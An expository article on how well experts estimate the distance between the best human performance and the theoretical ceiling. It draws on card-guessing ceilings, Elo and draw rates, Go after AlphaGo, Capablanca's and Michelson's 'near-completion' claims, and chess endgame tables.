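# How reliably experts judge the distance between human performance and the ceiling

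## What a performance ceiling is and how distance from it is measured

A performance ceiling is the best performance possible on a task under stated rules, information and resources. Experts often have a view on how close the best people in their field come to that ceiling. José Raúl Capablanca, then world chess champion, wrote in 1926 that masters were not far from being able to draw at will (translated by Winter in *Capablanca on Moscow, 1925*). In an old anecdote about the board game Go, which hyperpape repeats in the forum thread *Human level far below the optimum*, a top professional claims to be a match for God with a head start of three stones. Both claims are estimates of a distance that nobody at the time could measure. Such estimates matter for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because they imply a limit on how far a machine could surpass the best people.

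The *human frontier* is the best performance people have reached with the tools they had. *Headroom* is the distance between the human frontier and the ceiling, on a stated scale. A *plateau* is a period in which measured performance stops improving, whatever the cause. *Irreducible error* is the error that remains even with the best possible use of the available information.

For yes-or-no questions, irreducible error has an exact definition, called the Bayes error. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain set of test results have a disease. The best guess for any such patient is "ill", which will be wrong 20% of the time. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the Bayes error as the average, over all cases, of min(η, 1 − η), where η is the probability of "yes" given what the guesser can see. If a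 new blood test moves η closer to 0 or 1 for many patients, the Bayes error falls.

### How information and time set the ceiling

A card game makes the dependence on information easy to compute. Shuffle cards numbered 1 to n, deal them face down one at a time, and ask a player to name each one. Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020), in *Guessing about Guessing*, give the best expected number of correct guesses under three rules:

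- If the player learns nothing along the way, each guess is right with probability 1/n, and the expected total is 1.
- If the dealer says only "right" or "wrong", the best plan is to say "1" until it comes up, then "2", and so on. The expected total is 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … + 1/n!.
- If the dealer shows each card after the guess, the player should always name a card that is still in the deck. The expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

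For 52 cards the ceilings are 1, about 1.72 and about 4.54. The gap between the last two widens as the deck grows. *Extremal expectations in card guessing with partial feedback* (2026) notes that the ceiling with every card shown grows without limit, while the ceiling with right-or-wrong answers stays below about 1.72 for a deck of any size.

When a deck contains repeated cards, the ceiling also depends on how much time the player has. Experimenters testing for extrasensory perception used a deck of 25 cards, five each of five symbols, for which the three ceilings are 5, 6.65 and 8.65. Diaconis and Graham needed a computed recursion to get the middle figure, and Diaconis and colleagues consider optimal play far too complicated for a person to carry out in real time. They found a rule that a person could follow during play, which scores 6.61. For each symbol, the player takes the number of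 copies not yet confirmed, adds 0.35 for every wrong guess of that symbol so far, and names the symbol with the highest total. The ceiling for a player with a computer and plenty of time is therefore slightly higher than the best score anyone has shown to be possible with a few seconds per card.

The best long-term subjects in the old experiments never exceeded 6.63, a score that very good guessing can reach with right-or-wrong feedback. Such feedback sometimes leaked by accident when both people sat in the same room. An experimenter who believed that the subjects received no feedback would have thought 6.63 was well above the best possible average of 5.

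### Limits of the task, of people and of the method

When experts say a field is close to its limit, the limit may come from the task, from human beings or from the current method. A task limit binds every possible performer, as the limit of 6.65 does in the card game with right-or-wrong answers. A human limit comes from memory, speed, senses or muscle, and a machine need not share it. Astral Codex Ten's *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* sketches a model in which a bad doctor can remember five diseases before mixing up their symptoms and a great doctor can remember fifteen. Even accurate figures of this kind would not show how well the available symptoms could identify the disease, because they measure only doctors' memory. A method limit lasts only until somebody finds a better method.

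In psychology, *Plateaus and Asymptotes* (Gray, 2017) makes a related distinction between real limits on performance and "spurious" ones, where people have stopped improving but could go further. The newsletter Performance Science Digest applies this to sport. It classes high jumping before athletes learned to go over the bar backwards as a plateau, and running 100 metres in under eight seconds as beyond a physical limit.

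All of these can produce the same flat line on a chart of results. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Quality stayed comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. Anyone looking at the chart in 2015 could have taken the flat stretch for the limit of human ability. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. This suggests that the players' methods had been holding them back. Because KataGo is not a perfect judge, the chart shows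 how far professionals were from a stronger player, and the ceiling is somewhere beyond that.

Human limits can also distort a calculation meant to measure the task. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures for testing image-recognition programs. Researchers had about 50 people label each of 10,000 of these pictures, and others later used the disagreement among the labels to estimate the Bayes error. On a two-class version of the test, the estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an actual program, which would be impossible if the estimate were the true ceiling. Ushio and colleagues attribute the problem to the labelling. People saw the pictures after they had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the official labels were in effect based on the full-size versions, so the estimate included people's uncertainty about tiny images.

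Estimates of this kind have a further weakness. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) estimates the limit from a program's own stated probabilities, then changes only how confident those probabilities are, keeping all the program's answers fixed. The estimated limit moves across a whole range even though the program's accuracy stays the same.

### The Elo scale

In games, the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

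expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stronger player should therefore score about 91 points in 100 games. The expected score is 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and 0.99 for a gap of 800. After each game, the system adds K × (actual score − expected score) to the player's rating. K, which sets the size of the adjustment, is 40 for newcomers and 10 for established top players in international chess, according to Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*.

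The formula contains no ceiling. It uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction, and an improvement that all players share can leave the ratings where they were. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports what looks like such an improvement in 3.9 million chess games from 2015 to 2023. After a much stronger free chess program came out in the autumn of 2020, ratings barely moved, but the share of draws, which is higher among better players, rose by about four percentage points. Judged by the share of draws, a rating of 2000 after the program's release corresponded to about 2144 before it. The program is the likely cause, but this is not established because the study could not observe how players prepared.

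Placing the ceiling on an Elo scale requires knowing perfect play, meaning play that always keeps the best result a player can force from the position. Perfect play can be known for some small games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses the board game Hex on boards of up to 9 × 9, where a program plays perfectly, and sets that program's rating to zero, so every other rating gives a distance from the ceiling.

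### Draws and the choice of unit

In chess, draws compress the rating scale as play improves. Berg found that equally rated people drew 35% to 55% of their games and equally rated programs 46% to 84%, with stronger players drawing more often in both groups. In correspondence chess, where players may have weeks for a move and can consult programs, Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, puts draws at about 95% of games between top-rated players and warns that their ratings can stagnate as a result.

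The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the stronger player never loses and wins every game that does not end in a draw. Running the Elo formula backwards gives the rating gap:

| Share of draws | Stronger player's average score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.91 | about 400 |
| 50% | 0.75 | about 191 |
| 84% | 0.58 | about 56 |
| 95% | 0.525 | about 17 |

If chess is a draw with best play, a perfect player would lead an opponent who held the draw 95% of the time by only 17 rating points. Seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), use this limit on rating gaps to bound the rating of perfect play. If the leading program Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against every possible opponent, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above it, so perfect play would be rated no higher than the 3800s. That premise is plausible but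 unproven. The notes also extrapolate the relation between rating and move accuracy to zero errors, which gives anything from about 3200 to above 5000, depending on the measure of accuracy. The computer analysis behind those figures has a rating of only about 3100 to 3200, which is too weak to settle the matter.

"The rating of perfect play" is also ambiguous, because two chess players who never make a mistake could earn different ratings. One might choose at random among all the moves that keep a draw, which would make the game easier for a strong program, while the other might choose the move that poses the most problems for its opponent, and so win more often.

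Games of Go almost never end in a draw, and the distortion is in the opposite direction. Go players traditionally measure differences in skill in handicap stones, which are extra stones the weaker player places on the board before the game. One contributor to hyperpape's thread imagined a player more than 1,000 Elo points below perfect play to whom a perfect opponent still could not give one stone and expect to win. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker player wins about three games in a thousand. If that player loses the rest by only a point or two of territory, the gap is very large in Elo but very small in stones. The contributor would call such a player close to perfect, but someone betting on the games would not.

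The same thing happens outside games. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) points out that when one answer is very common, a program that always gives it has an error rate close to zero without having learned anything. If 1% of patients are ill, always answering "healthy" produces 1% error and seems to leave at most one percentage point of headroom. But the average of the program's error rates among the ill (100%) and the healthy (0%) is 50%.

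Sometimes the measure has its own ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that language models cannot legitimately score much above 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If scores levelled off near there, we could infer little from them about how much more there was to know.

### Headroom and timing

An expert can be right about how much headroom exists and wrong about when a machine will use it, or the reverse. Headroom depends on the task and the best human performance, while timing depends on whether someone finds a method that works, and on computing power, money and interest. Long experience of a game gives some evidence about its headroom but may give none about the state of programming.

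How far human performance is from the ceiling is a separate question from how soon a machine will surpass it. In 2015, a Go professional might have thought that people understood only a small part of the game and that no program would beat a champion for another 20 years. That professional would have been right about the headroom and badly wrong about the date. Someone else might think that champions are almost perfect and still predict correctly that a machine will pass them next year. In the card game with 25 cards, a computer can already play optimally, which gains about 0.04 of a card per deck over the simple rule.

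A machine can make many mistakes and still outperform every human when the best human performance is far below the ceiling. If the best humans are already close to the ceiling, the machine must be nearly perfect to beat them, and its lead will be small on the chosen scale.

### Why the distance is hard to judge from inside a field

Experts usually judge the distance to the ceiling by the errors they find in the best performances. They can count only the errors that someone can identify, and the people identifying them are mostly other experts. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how strong players usually review a game together afterwards and favour moves that are popular or approved by prestigious players. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called a certain eighth move poor. The move had a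 respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. Go Seigen may well have been right, but once nobody played the move, professional games could no longer provide evidence either way.

Good moves that nobody considers are even harder to count. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Before 2016, someone reviewing a human game would have been unlikely to count missing such a move as a mistake. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses move 37 as a leading example of knowledge that machines have and people lack.

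Comparison with peers does not reveal a bad habit that all the players share, because they seldom lose to one another because of it. Experiments with new moves could even have strengthened the habit. In Shin and colleagues' data, new moves scored about 0.61 lower on the index of quality than other moves before the strong programs arrived, and only about 0.09 lower afterwards. A professional in the 1990s who tried something new was therefore playing worse on average, and had some reason to conclude that the accepted moves were close to the best available. In medicine, even this kind of feedback is often missing. In *Why skills plateau*, afrakt observes that doctors may wait a long time to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and sometimes never do.

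But shared habits are not necessarily bad. Beheim found that AI disrupted the distribution of opening moves in Go only modestly and briefly, which suggests that people and programs were converging. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a similar pattern from a replay of 300 years of human games, in which the players' choices agreed with a modern program's increasingly often over time. Professionals had apparently been improving long before 2016, without any way to tell how far they still were from the ceiling.

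## What chess masters and physicists wrote about approaching completion

Capablanca's remark about drawing at will comes from his account of the 1925 Moscow tournament, which a Cuban journal published in the spring of 1926. He had finished third, behind Efim Bogoljubow and the former world champion Emanuel Lasker, and had lost two games to players he considered of lesser rank. His claim is more qualified in Winter's full translation than its reputation suggests. Capablanca denied ever having said that chess had reached its limit or that drawing was easy. He accepted that nobody could yet draw at will and that he might be wrong to think players soon could.

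Capablanca based his case partly on his own record, having gone eight years without losing a game until Richard Réti beat him in New York in 1924. When he was fit and in practice, as at the end of the Moscow event, he could not understand how anyone could beat him if he was content to draw. He also argued that second-rank masters had become almost invincible by learning openings, and that Alexander Alekhine, then 33, knew every tournament and match game of the past 25 years. He wrote that three-quarters of the process had taken place in only 20 years, and asked what would happen within 50. He feared that technique would put talent on a level with genius and make chess resemble draughts.

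Capablanca did not say what his "three-quarters" was a fraction of. If he meant three-quarters of all the progress made so far, the figure describes the speed of recent improvement but not the distance left. If he meant three-quarters of the way to invincibility, he would have needed to know what level of play would be invincible.

As a remedy, he proposed a board of 10 × 10 squares instead of 8 × 8. Each side would have two more pawns and two new pieces, one combining the moves of bishop and knight and the other those of rook and knight. Pawns could advance one, two or three squares. Ordinary chess would continue, and masters would play the larger game, which he expected to limit the influence of technique for at least a few centuries. He argued that the great masters generally lost their way in large combinations, and that modern technique had made such combinations rare. This suggests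 that masters had become good at avoiding the positions they could not handle, which fits poorly with the idea that they were close to mastering chess.

Capablanca repeatedly shortened his estimate of how long chess had left. In a July 1928 article, which Winter quotes in translation, he recalled giving it at most 50 years in 1921 and only 25 two or three years later. He now gave it ten. By then, he predicted, half a dozen players would be able to draw virtually at will, and if one of them won a game in ten it would be more by accident than anything else. The three estimates imply deadlines of 1971, about 1948 and 1938. Winter has not found what Capablanca wrote in 1921, so the 50-year figure rests on Capablanca's later recollection. Winter also corrects a common story that Capablanca proposed new rules only after he lost the world title to Alekhine in 1927, since the article on Moscow came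 out while he was still champion.

### Lasker's argument and the reaction of other masters

Lasker had already warned that chess would die "the death of the draw". He explained why in a December 1928 letter to the Manchester Guardian, reproduced in *The Gift of Chess* (Best of Chess Fischer Newspaper Archives). He argued that because chess is finite, masters will eventually work out its last mysteries, amateurs will learn the answers from them, and the game will stop developing. He called this argument purely theoretical and said it should not be confused with claims about living masters. He thought the danger was real but not imminent, and guessed that inventive players such as Alekhine and Bogoljubow would keep chess healthy for another generation.

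The argument shows that chess has a ceiling, but not that people will reach it, because a finite game can still be far too large for anyone to work out. William Hartston, in a passage reprinted in Winter's *Chess Draws*, puts the number of possible chess games at around 10^120, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the universe. Lasker's guess about the next generation, which he labelled as conjecture, was the part that events could test, and it was more accurate than Capablanca's forecast of ten years.

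Lasker thought Capablanca's proposed remedy "arbitrary and clumsy" and suggested abolishing castling instead. Akiba Rubinstein also opposed the plan. Alekhine said in 1933 that chess needed no change at present because it still held new wonders. Friedel (2025) names Edward Lasker and Géza Maróczy as supporters who played test games with Capablanca, in *Capablanca and the question of draws*. The American master Frank Marshall also disliked leading players' cautious style, but preferred to make them draw lots for their openings.

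Opponents of the new rules could still accept part of the diagnosis. In 1935 Alekhine wrote that it was practically impossible for Black to force a winning position against a player of master strength who was content to draw. This is close to half of Capablanca's claim, since it means that a master playing White could usually draw at will. Alekhine had himself beaten Capablanca in their 1927 title match, winning six of the 34 games and drawing 25.

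### Draw rates in later human play

The Independent published the share of draws in a selection of the century's great tournaments, which cover all three of Capablanca's deadlines:

| Event | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|
| St Petersburg 1909 | 33% |
| New York 1924 | 35% |
| New York 1927 | 60% |
| Nottingham 1936 | 40% |
| AVRO 1938 | 57% |
| World championship tournament 1948 | 38% |
| Zurich 1953 | 56% |
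| Santa Monica 1966 | 61% |
| Montreal 1978 | 58% |
| Reykjavik 1988 | 62% |
| Linares 1990–1999 | 46% |
| Wijk aan Zee 1999 | 55% |

If Capablanca had been right about 1938, roughly nine in ten games between the best players would have ended in draws. At that year's AVRO tournament, which brought together eight of the world's strongest players, 57% of games were drawn. Ten years later, in the tournament for the vacant world title, 38% were. Draw rates at the events on either side of 1971 were also well below nine in ten.

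The jump from 35% to 60% between the two New York tournaments may have influenced Capablanca's shortest forecast, which came soon after, although he did not cite it. By 1936 the rate had fallen to 40% at Nottingham. Single tournaments contain too few games to support a trend, and The Independent's writer warned that even the full list of 2,062 games was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

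Larger collections of games indicate a slow rise in the draw rate. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning* (2012) covers 73,444 high-level games from two centuries, of which 43% were draws. Olson (2014) found in *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* that draws were more common than a hundred years earlier. The rate had dipped slightly since 1980, but Olson thought this could be noise.

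Some draws are weak evidence of skill because the players agree to stop before seriously competing. In *What exactly is the problem of draws*, Sonas separated these out by counting draws of fewer than 25 moves between players in the world's top 20. These fell from almost 30% of games between top-20 players in the early 1980s to barely 10%, perhaps partly because of changes to scoring and limits on draw offers. Over the last 20 years of the same data, the overall draw rate rose even as quick draws became less common, which is some evidence that elite players had become harder to beat.

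World title matches have sometimes had as many draws as Capablanca expected. All 12 classical games between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana in 2018 were draws, which had never happened before in a championship, according to SmarterChess's *Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws?* (2018). The next few matches had more decisive games, including six of the 14 classical games in 2023 and five of 14 in 2024. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) reports that Javokhir Sindarov led Gukesh Dommaraju by two points after ten games of the 2026 match in Geneva, and that Gukesh had not won any. Sindarov had therefore won two games and drawn eight.

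Capablanca was therefore right about the direction for the very best players but wrong by many decades about the speed. But he was extrapolating from what people could learn from books and one another, while today's grandmasters prepare with programs far stronger than themselves. Nobody can say what the draw rate would be now without those programs.

### Drawing with other people and playing perfectly

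Capablanca predicted the results of games between human players. He did not claim that those players were close to perfect play, though readers easily confuse the two. If every game contained one losing mistake and opponents punished only a fifth of those mistakes, 80% of the games would be draws, and every draw would include a serious error.

Real draws often contain missed wins, though they score the same as perfectly played ones. R. J. Broadbent and W. A. Fairhurst agreed a draw at a tournament in London in 1946, and Fairhurst later found that he had a forced win in the final position. In the drawn tenth game of the 2026 match, Sindarov's questionable 16th move let Gukesh launch a powerful attack. Gukesh then overlooked the best 25th move and lost his largest advantage of the match, and Sindarov later failed to use a slight advantage of his own, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10*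 (2026).

Richard Penn reasoned in 1842 that a perfectly played game of chess must end in a draw. Because the most celebrated players of his day still beat each other, he concluded that better players than any yet known might be possible. Wilhelm Steinitz wrote in 1889 that all experts accepted Penn's assumption about perfect play, but L. Roussy, a Swiss author, argued in 1919 that White should win. If Penn's assumption is right, every decisive game contains at least one mistake, but it doesn't follow that players who draw many games make few mistakes.

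Readers in 1926 had better evidence than draw rates. Lasker, Alekhine, Max Euwe, Rudolf Spielmann and Savielly Tartakower all published analysis of Capablanca's own game against Bogoljubow at Moscow. *Analytical Disaccord* (Winter, 1996) compares their comments and finds profound disagreement. If the best players in the world could not agree which moves were mistakes after weeks of study, they could hardly have estimated how many mistakes they were making at the board. Because the game was unusually difficult, the disagreement indicates the limits of their understanding better than it indicates their ordinary standard.

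Computer analysis has since confirmed that there was room to improve. The software company Mode compared each move in world championship games with the move preferred by the chess program Stockfish, and measured the average loss in hundredths of a pawn. Play had become steadily more precise, with faster improvement in the most recent decade. *Exact, Exacting* (cynosureChess, 2021) noted that losses at the start of the 2021 match were strikingly low even for top grandmasters. Quiet positions also lower this figure because they offer fewer ways to go wrong, so part of the trend may reflect a change of style.

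### Physics at the end of the nineteenth century

Physicists a generation before Capablanca was champion made similar statements about physics. For them, the ceiling was a complete set of fundamental laws. Like the chess masters, they had no way to measure how far they were from it.

The most famous passage is from Albert Michelson, who in 1907 became the first American to win the Nobel Prize in physics. Some sources date it to 1894 and others to 1899, because he made the claim twice in different words. In July 1894, at the dedication of the Ryerson Physical Laboratory in Chicago, he said that it is never safe to affirm that physics has no greater marvels in store, but that most of the grand underlying principles had probably been firmly established. He also cited an unnamed eminent physicist's view that future truths lay in the sixth place of decimals. He went further in 1899, in lectures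 later printed as *Light Waves and Their Uses*, saying that the more important fundamental laws and facts "have all been discovered" and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Physics World's *When physics was ‘made in the USA’* quotes the 1899 version.

Michelson's judgement looks worse in 1899 than in 1894, because X-rays (1895), radioactivity (1896) and the electron (1897) had been discovered in between. He evidently thought these discoveries added to physics without overturning its basic laws. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900.

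Michelson expected work in the sixth decimal place to lead to discoveries, not just to refine known values. In the printed lectures he explained that very precise measurements reveal apparent exceptions to known laws, and that these exceptions lead to new facts. Astronomers had found Neptune from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and Lord Rayleigh had found a new gas in the air, argon, by weighing nitrogen carefully. But Michelson was wrong to expect that no discovery would overturn the established laws. James Clerk Maxwell had already said in 1871 that the real reward of careful measurement was new fields of research and new scientific ideas.

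According to Physics World, Michelson wrongly believed that the eminent physicist he was quoting was Lord Kelvin. In many popular accounts, Kelvin announced in 1900 that there was nothing new to discover in physics and that only more precise measurement remained. Nobody has traced this to anything Kelvin wrote or said. It reads like a paraphrase of Michelson, whose misattribution may have helped get the idea credited to Kelvin.

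Kelvin's actual words in 1900 suggest the opposite. *A Sense of Crisis* (Kragh, 2014) describes his lecture at the Royal Institution on 27 April about two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. One concerned the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. The Earth should have been moving through it, but no experiment could detect any effect of the motion. Michelson himself had made the best-known attempt, with Edward Morley in 1887.

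The other cloud came from the theory of gases. By the equipartition theorem, each independent way in which a molecule can hold energy gets an equal share on average. If there are f such shares, a gas should have a ratio of heat capacities (at constant pressure and at constant volume) of

γ = 1 + 2/f.

A molecule shaped like a rigid dumb-bell has three shares for travelling and two for rotating. With f = 5 the ratio is 1.4, which agrees with measurements on air. If the dumb-bell can also vibrate along its length, that adds two shares, and with f = 7 the ratio falls to about 1.29. The heat measurements therefore fitted only molecules with no moving parts inside, but the light that gases emit indicated that molecules had a complicated internal structure. Gooday and Mitchell (2013), in *Rethinking ‘Classical Physics’*, report that Kelvin recommended giving up the theorem altogether. Quantum theory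 later explained why such vibrations take up almost no energy at ordinary temperatures, and Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity did without the ether.

When Max Planck was starting his studies in Munich in the 1870s, he asked the physicist Philipp von Jolly about the prospects of the subject. Jolly told him that physics was almost fully mature and that theoretical physics was approaching the completeness geometry had long had. Planck recounted this in a lecture in 1924, half a century after the conversation and long after his own work had proved Jolly wrong. There is no particular reason to doubt the gist, but the wording is Planck's.

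### How common the belief was, and what could have warned a careful reader

Kragh writes that some physicists thought their science essentially complete, but that this was "hardly the generally held view", and cites studies by Lawrence Badash (1972) and Simon Schaffer (2000). He calls the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's picture of a dull, orthodox age a caricature. In the 1890s physicists argued openly about whether mechanics could be the foundation of everything. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to replace mechanics with a science based on energy, and others hoped to build matter out of the ether.

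In *When Science Went Modern*, Daston (2016) notes that John Stuart Mill could describe the physical sciences in 1831 as always growing and never changing. She finds that by 1900 many scientists felt something closer to vertigo, because theories replaced one another so quickly that they wondered whether any result would last. Kragh thinks only a minority in the 1890s saw a serious crisis in the mechanical view of the world. These accounts are compatible, because a physicist might expect constant revision without expecting mechanics itself to fall. Both historians rely mainly on published writing. Kragh estimates that there were between 1,200 and 1,500 academic physicists around 1900, and nobody surveyed them.

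The "classical physics" that was supposedly complete is partly a later construction. In a study that Gooday and Mitchell discuss, Richard Staley argues that Planck created the contrast between "classical" and "modern" physics at a conference in 1911. Gooday and Mitchell think the two labels emerged separately, in a process that lasted into the 1930s. On either account, physicists grouped the older theories into a single finished system after they had begun replacing those theories. Michelson's generation was less unified than modern readers assume if they imagine him defending "classical physics".

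A careful reader in the 1890s had reason to doubt that physics was nearly complete. Besides the two problems Kelvin chose, astronomers had known since the late 1850s that Mercury's orbit did not quite obey Newton's law of gravitation. In 1892 Henri Poincaré called for more precise calculations to test whether that law could explain all astronomical motions. Physicists also disagreed about the second law of thermodynamics, which gives time a direction that the laws of mechanics lack. A chess master in 1926 had no evidence as definite as these published discrepancies between theory and observation.

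Still, a discrepancy does not show how much of a theory will have to change. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune and left Newton's law of gravity intact. Mercury's orbit looked like the same kind of problem, but explaining it took Einstein's general theory of relativity, in 1915. A reader in the 1890s could reasonably have concluded that physics was incomplete, but would have needed much more luck to predict that the remaining problems would overturn its foundations.

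### What such testimony is worth

Most people come across these statements in collections of failed predictions. Such collections cannot show how often experts are wrong, because people have no reason to repeat a claim that a field is nearly finished unless a revolution follows and makes it a good story.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 experts say their field is close to its limit, and 40 of them are wrong. If people remember half of the wrong claims but only one in 20 of the right ones, the collection will contain 20 failures and three successes. Its failure rate will be 87%, although the true rate was 40%. To work out the true rate, a reader would need to know how much more likely people were to remember a failure, and collections of quotations don't include that information.

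Capablanca's article compared chess with draughts, assuming that technique had already made draws the normal result in draughts. That assumption held up well, and a computer later proved that draughts is a draw with best play, but people forget it and remember his claim about chess. ChessBase's *What's the matter with draws?* calls the belief that chess would soon be played out "extremely wrong", which is fair to his 1928 forecast but less so to his 1926 article.

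Quotations also become bolder as people copy them. Friedel's abridgement of the Moscow account leaves out Capablanca's admission that he might be wrong and his condition that he be healthy and in practice. Popular versions of Michelson usually omit his opening caution about future marvels. Quotations can also become weaker. The German text of Lasker's warning, in the 1926 edition of his booklet, says that chess will "soon" (*bald*) die the death of the draw, but the English translation printed in a British magazine in 1921 lacks that word. A reader of the German could count Lasker as a failed forecaster, but the English version gives no time frame to judge him by.

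In 1922 Capablanca complained in The Times that people had misquoted him as saying chess had reached its limit. Six years later he wrote that in 1921 he had given chess 50 years. The two statements are compatible, since a game with 50 years left has not reached its limit, but someone collecting predictions about the end of chess could cite either one.

A fairer test would start with a fixed body of writing, such as every presidential address to a scientific society over 50 years. Researchers would have to record each claim about how much remained to be done, in the speaker's own words, before looking up what happened next.

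## Solved games, where perfect play is known

In a few games, computers have worked out perfect play, so researchers can compare both the players' moves and the experts' opinions with the true answer.

### Working backwards from the end

The method starts with finished positions, whose results are certain, and works back towards the opening. A made-up game can show every step. Two players take turns moving a single counter between six squares, using only the moves in the table, and a player who cannot move loses.

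| Square | Possible moves | Result for the player about to move |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | loss |
| B | to A | win |
| C | to B | loss |
| D | to C or E | win |
| E | to D or F | draw |
| F | to B or E | draw |

A is a loss by the rules. B is a win, because the player can move to A and leave the opponent stuck. C is a loss, because its only move gives the opponent B. D is a win, because the player can move to C. This reasoning doesn't label E or F as a win or a loss. Moving from E to D or from F to B would lose, so two careful players will move the counter back and forth between E and F forever. Positions still unlabelled at the end are draws.

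In a solved game, an error can be defined exactly as a move that leaves the player with a worse result than the position allowed. Moving from D to E, for example, is an error because it turns a win into a draw.

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, used this method on the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) recounts his explanation. The program generated all 1.9 million legal positions and marked each checkmate with a zero. Working backwards, it then put a one on every position from which a player could give checkmate at once, a two on every position in which all the legal moves led to positions it had already marked, and so on. The job took half a day on a mainframe. More than 1.7 million positions received a number, and the highest was 61 single moves, so the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves of its own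 to win.

Programmers have since extended these endgame tables to every position with up to seven pieces. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven, and work on eight pieces was still under way in 2026.

### What endgame tables showed about expert opinion

Chess writers had known since the eighteenth century that the queen beats the rook, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book on this one ending. These writers were right about the result but underestimated the difficulty. Friedel recalls challenging strong players at a tournament in New Jersey to win with the queen. The players called it "quite easy" and then failed repeatedly against a computer's perfect defence.

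The best-known expert to fail was the grandmaster Walter Browne, a several-time US champion. *(Game-)tree searcher search* dates the contest to 1977, while other accounts give 1978. Browne had the queen in one of the two hardest positions, where perfect play needs 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves, Browne saw that he could not finish in time and agreed to a draw. According to the encyclopaedia article *Computer chess*, he was still 17 moves from checkmate. Perfect play forces checkmate from any winning position in this ending within 35 moves, so Browne had used 45 moves to make progress that a perfect player would have made in at most 18.

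Yet none of those 45 moves was an error in the sense used for the six-square game. The final position was still a theoretical win, and a perfect defender would not have let Browne regain a win he had thrown away. He failed only because he was too slow for the rule. He studied the ending, tried again soon afterwards from a position that needed 30 moves with perfect play, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

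Friedel also persuaded the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to try together, in a hurried session in a Brussels press room, and they failed too. Peter Leko, then 14, failed one evening, worked out a method overnight and won flawlessly the next morning. Friedel is recalling informal trials, but Leko's and Browne's recoveries suggest that the players had lacked a method rather than reached the limit of human ability. The grandmaster John Nunn later described the win in stages and concluded that a strong player could work out one of them during a game but had to learn another beforehand. Players had probably thought the ending easy because their human opponents did not know the best defence either.

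In the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, the experts were wrong about the result itself. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position that they thought the bishops could not break. They believed the bishops won in most cases, but not if the defender reached a position like this one. Some later accounts wrongly say they considered the ending a draw in general. According to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the chess endings magazine EG, every authority since 1851 had agreed with them.

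The magazine's editor, John Roycroft, had come close to refuting them. In 1972 he showed that the bishops could force the defender out of the corner, but he thought the defender could probably set up the same defence in another one. In 1983 Thompson's program showed that the bishops always win, apart from some exceptional short draws, although they may need 66 moves. Roycroft divided the longest win into phases and found that the analysts had missed the fourth, in which the bishops have driven the defender out of the Kling and Horwitz position and need about 23 moves that appeared in no book. He described the "excruciating slowness and mystery" of these moves.

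The discovery also led the international chess federation to allow 75 moves instead of 50 in this ending and several others in 1988. The federation restored the limit of 50 in 1992, so the positions with the longest wins are again draws in tournament play.

The tables have changed several verdicts of this kind, but they have rarely overturned the accepted result of a major textbook position. Experts were mostly right about who should win, but less reliable about how hard the win would be and whether a defence that had held against every known plan would hold against every possible one.

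### How often players make errors

Browne played a handful of games in a single ending. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, graded many more decisions, using tables for positions with six or fewer pieces. They drew on about 200 million games from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play online, and about one million international tournament games between the world's strongest players. They excluded positions that were already lost, since no move could make the result worse, which left 24.6 million decisions from the amateur games and 880,000 from the tournament games. They called a move a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force.

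Their main measure of difficulty is *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves in a position that are blunders. Someone choosing moves at random would blunder at this rate. Square D in the six-square game has a blunder potential of ½, because one of its two moves gives up the win.

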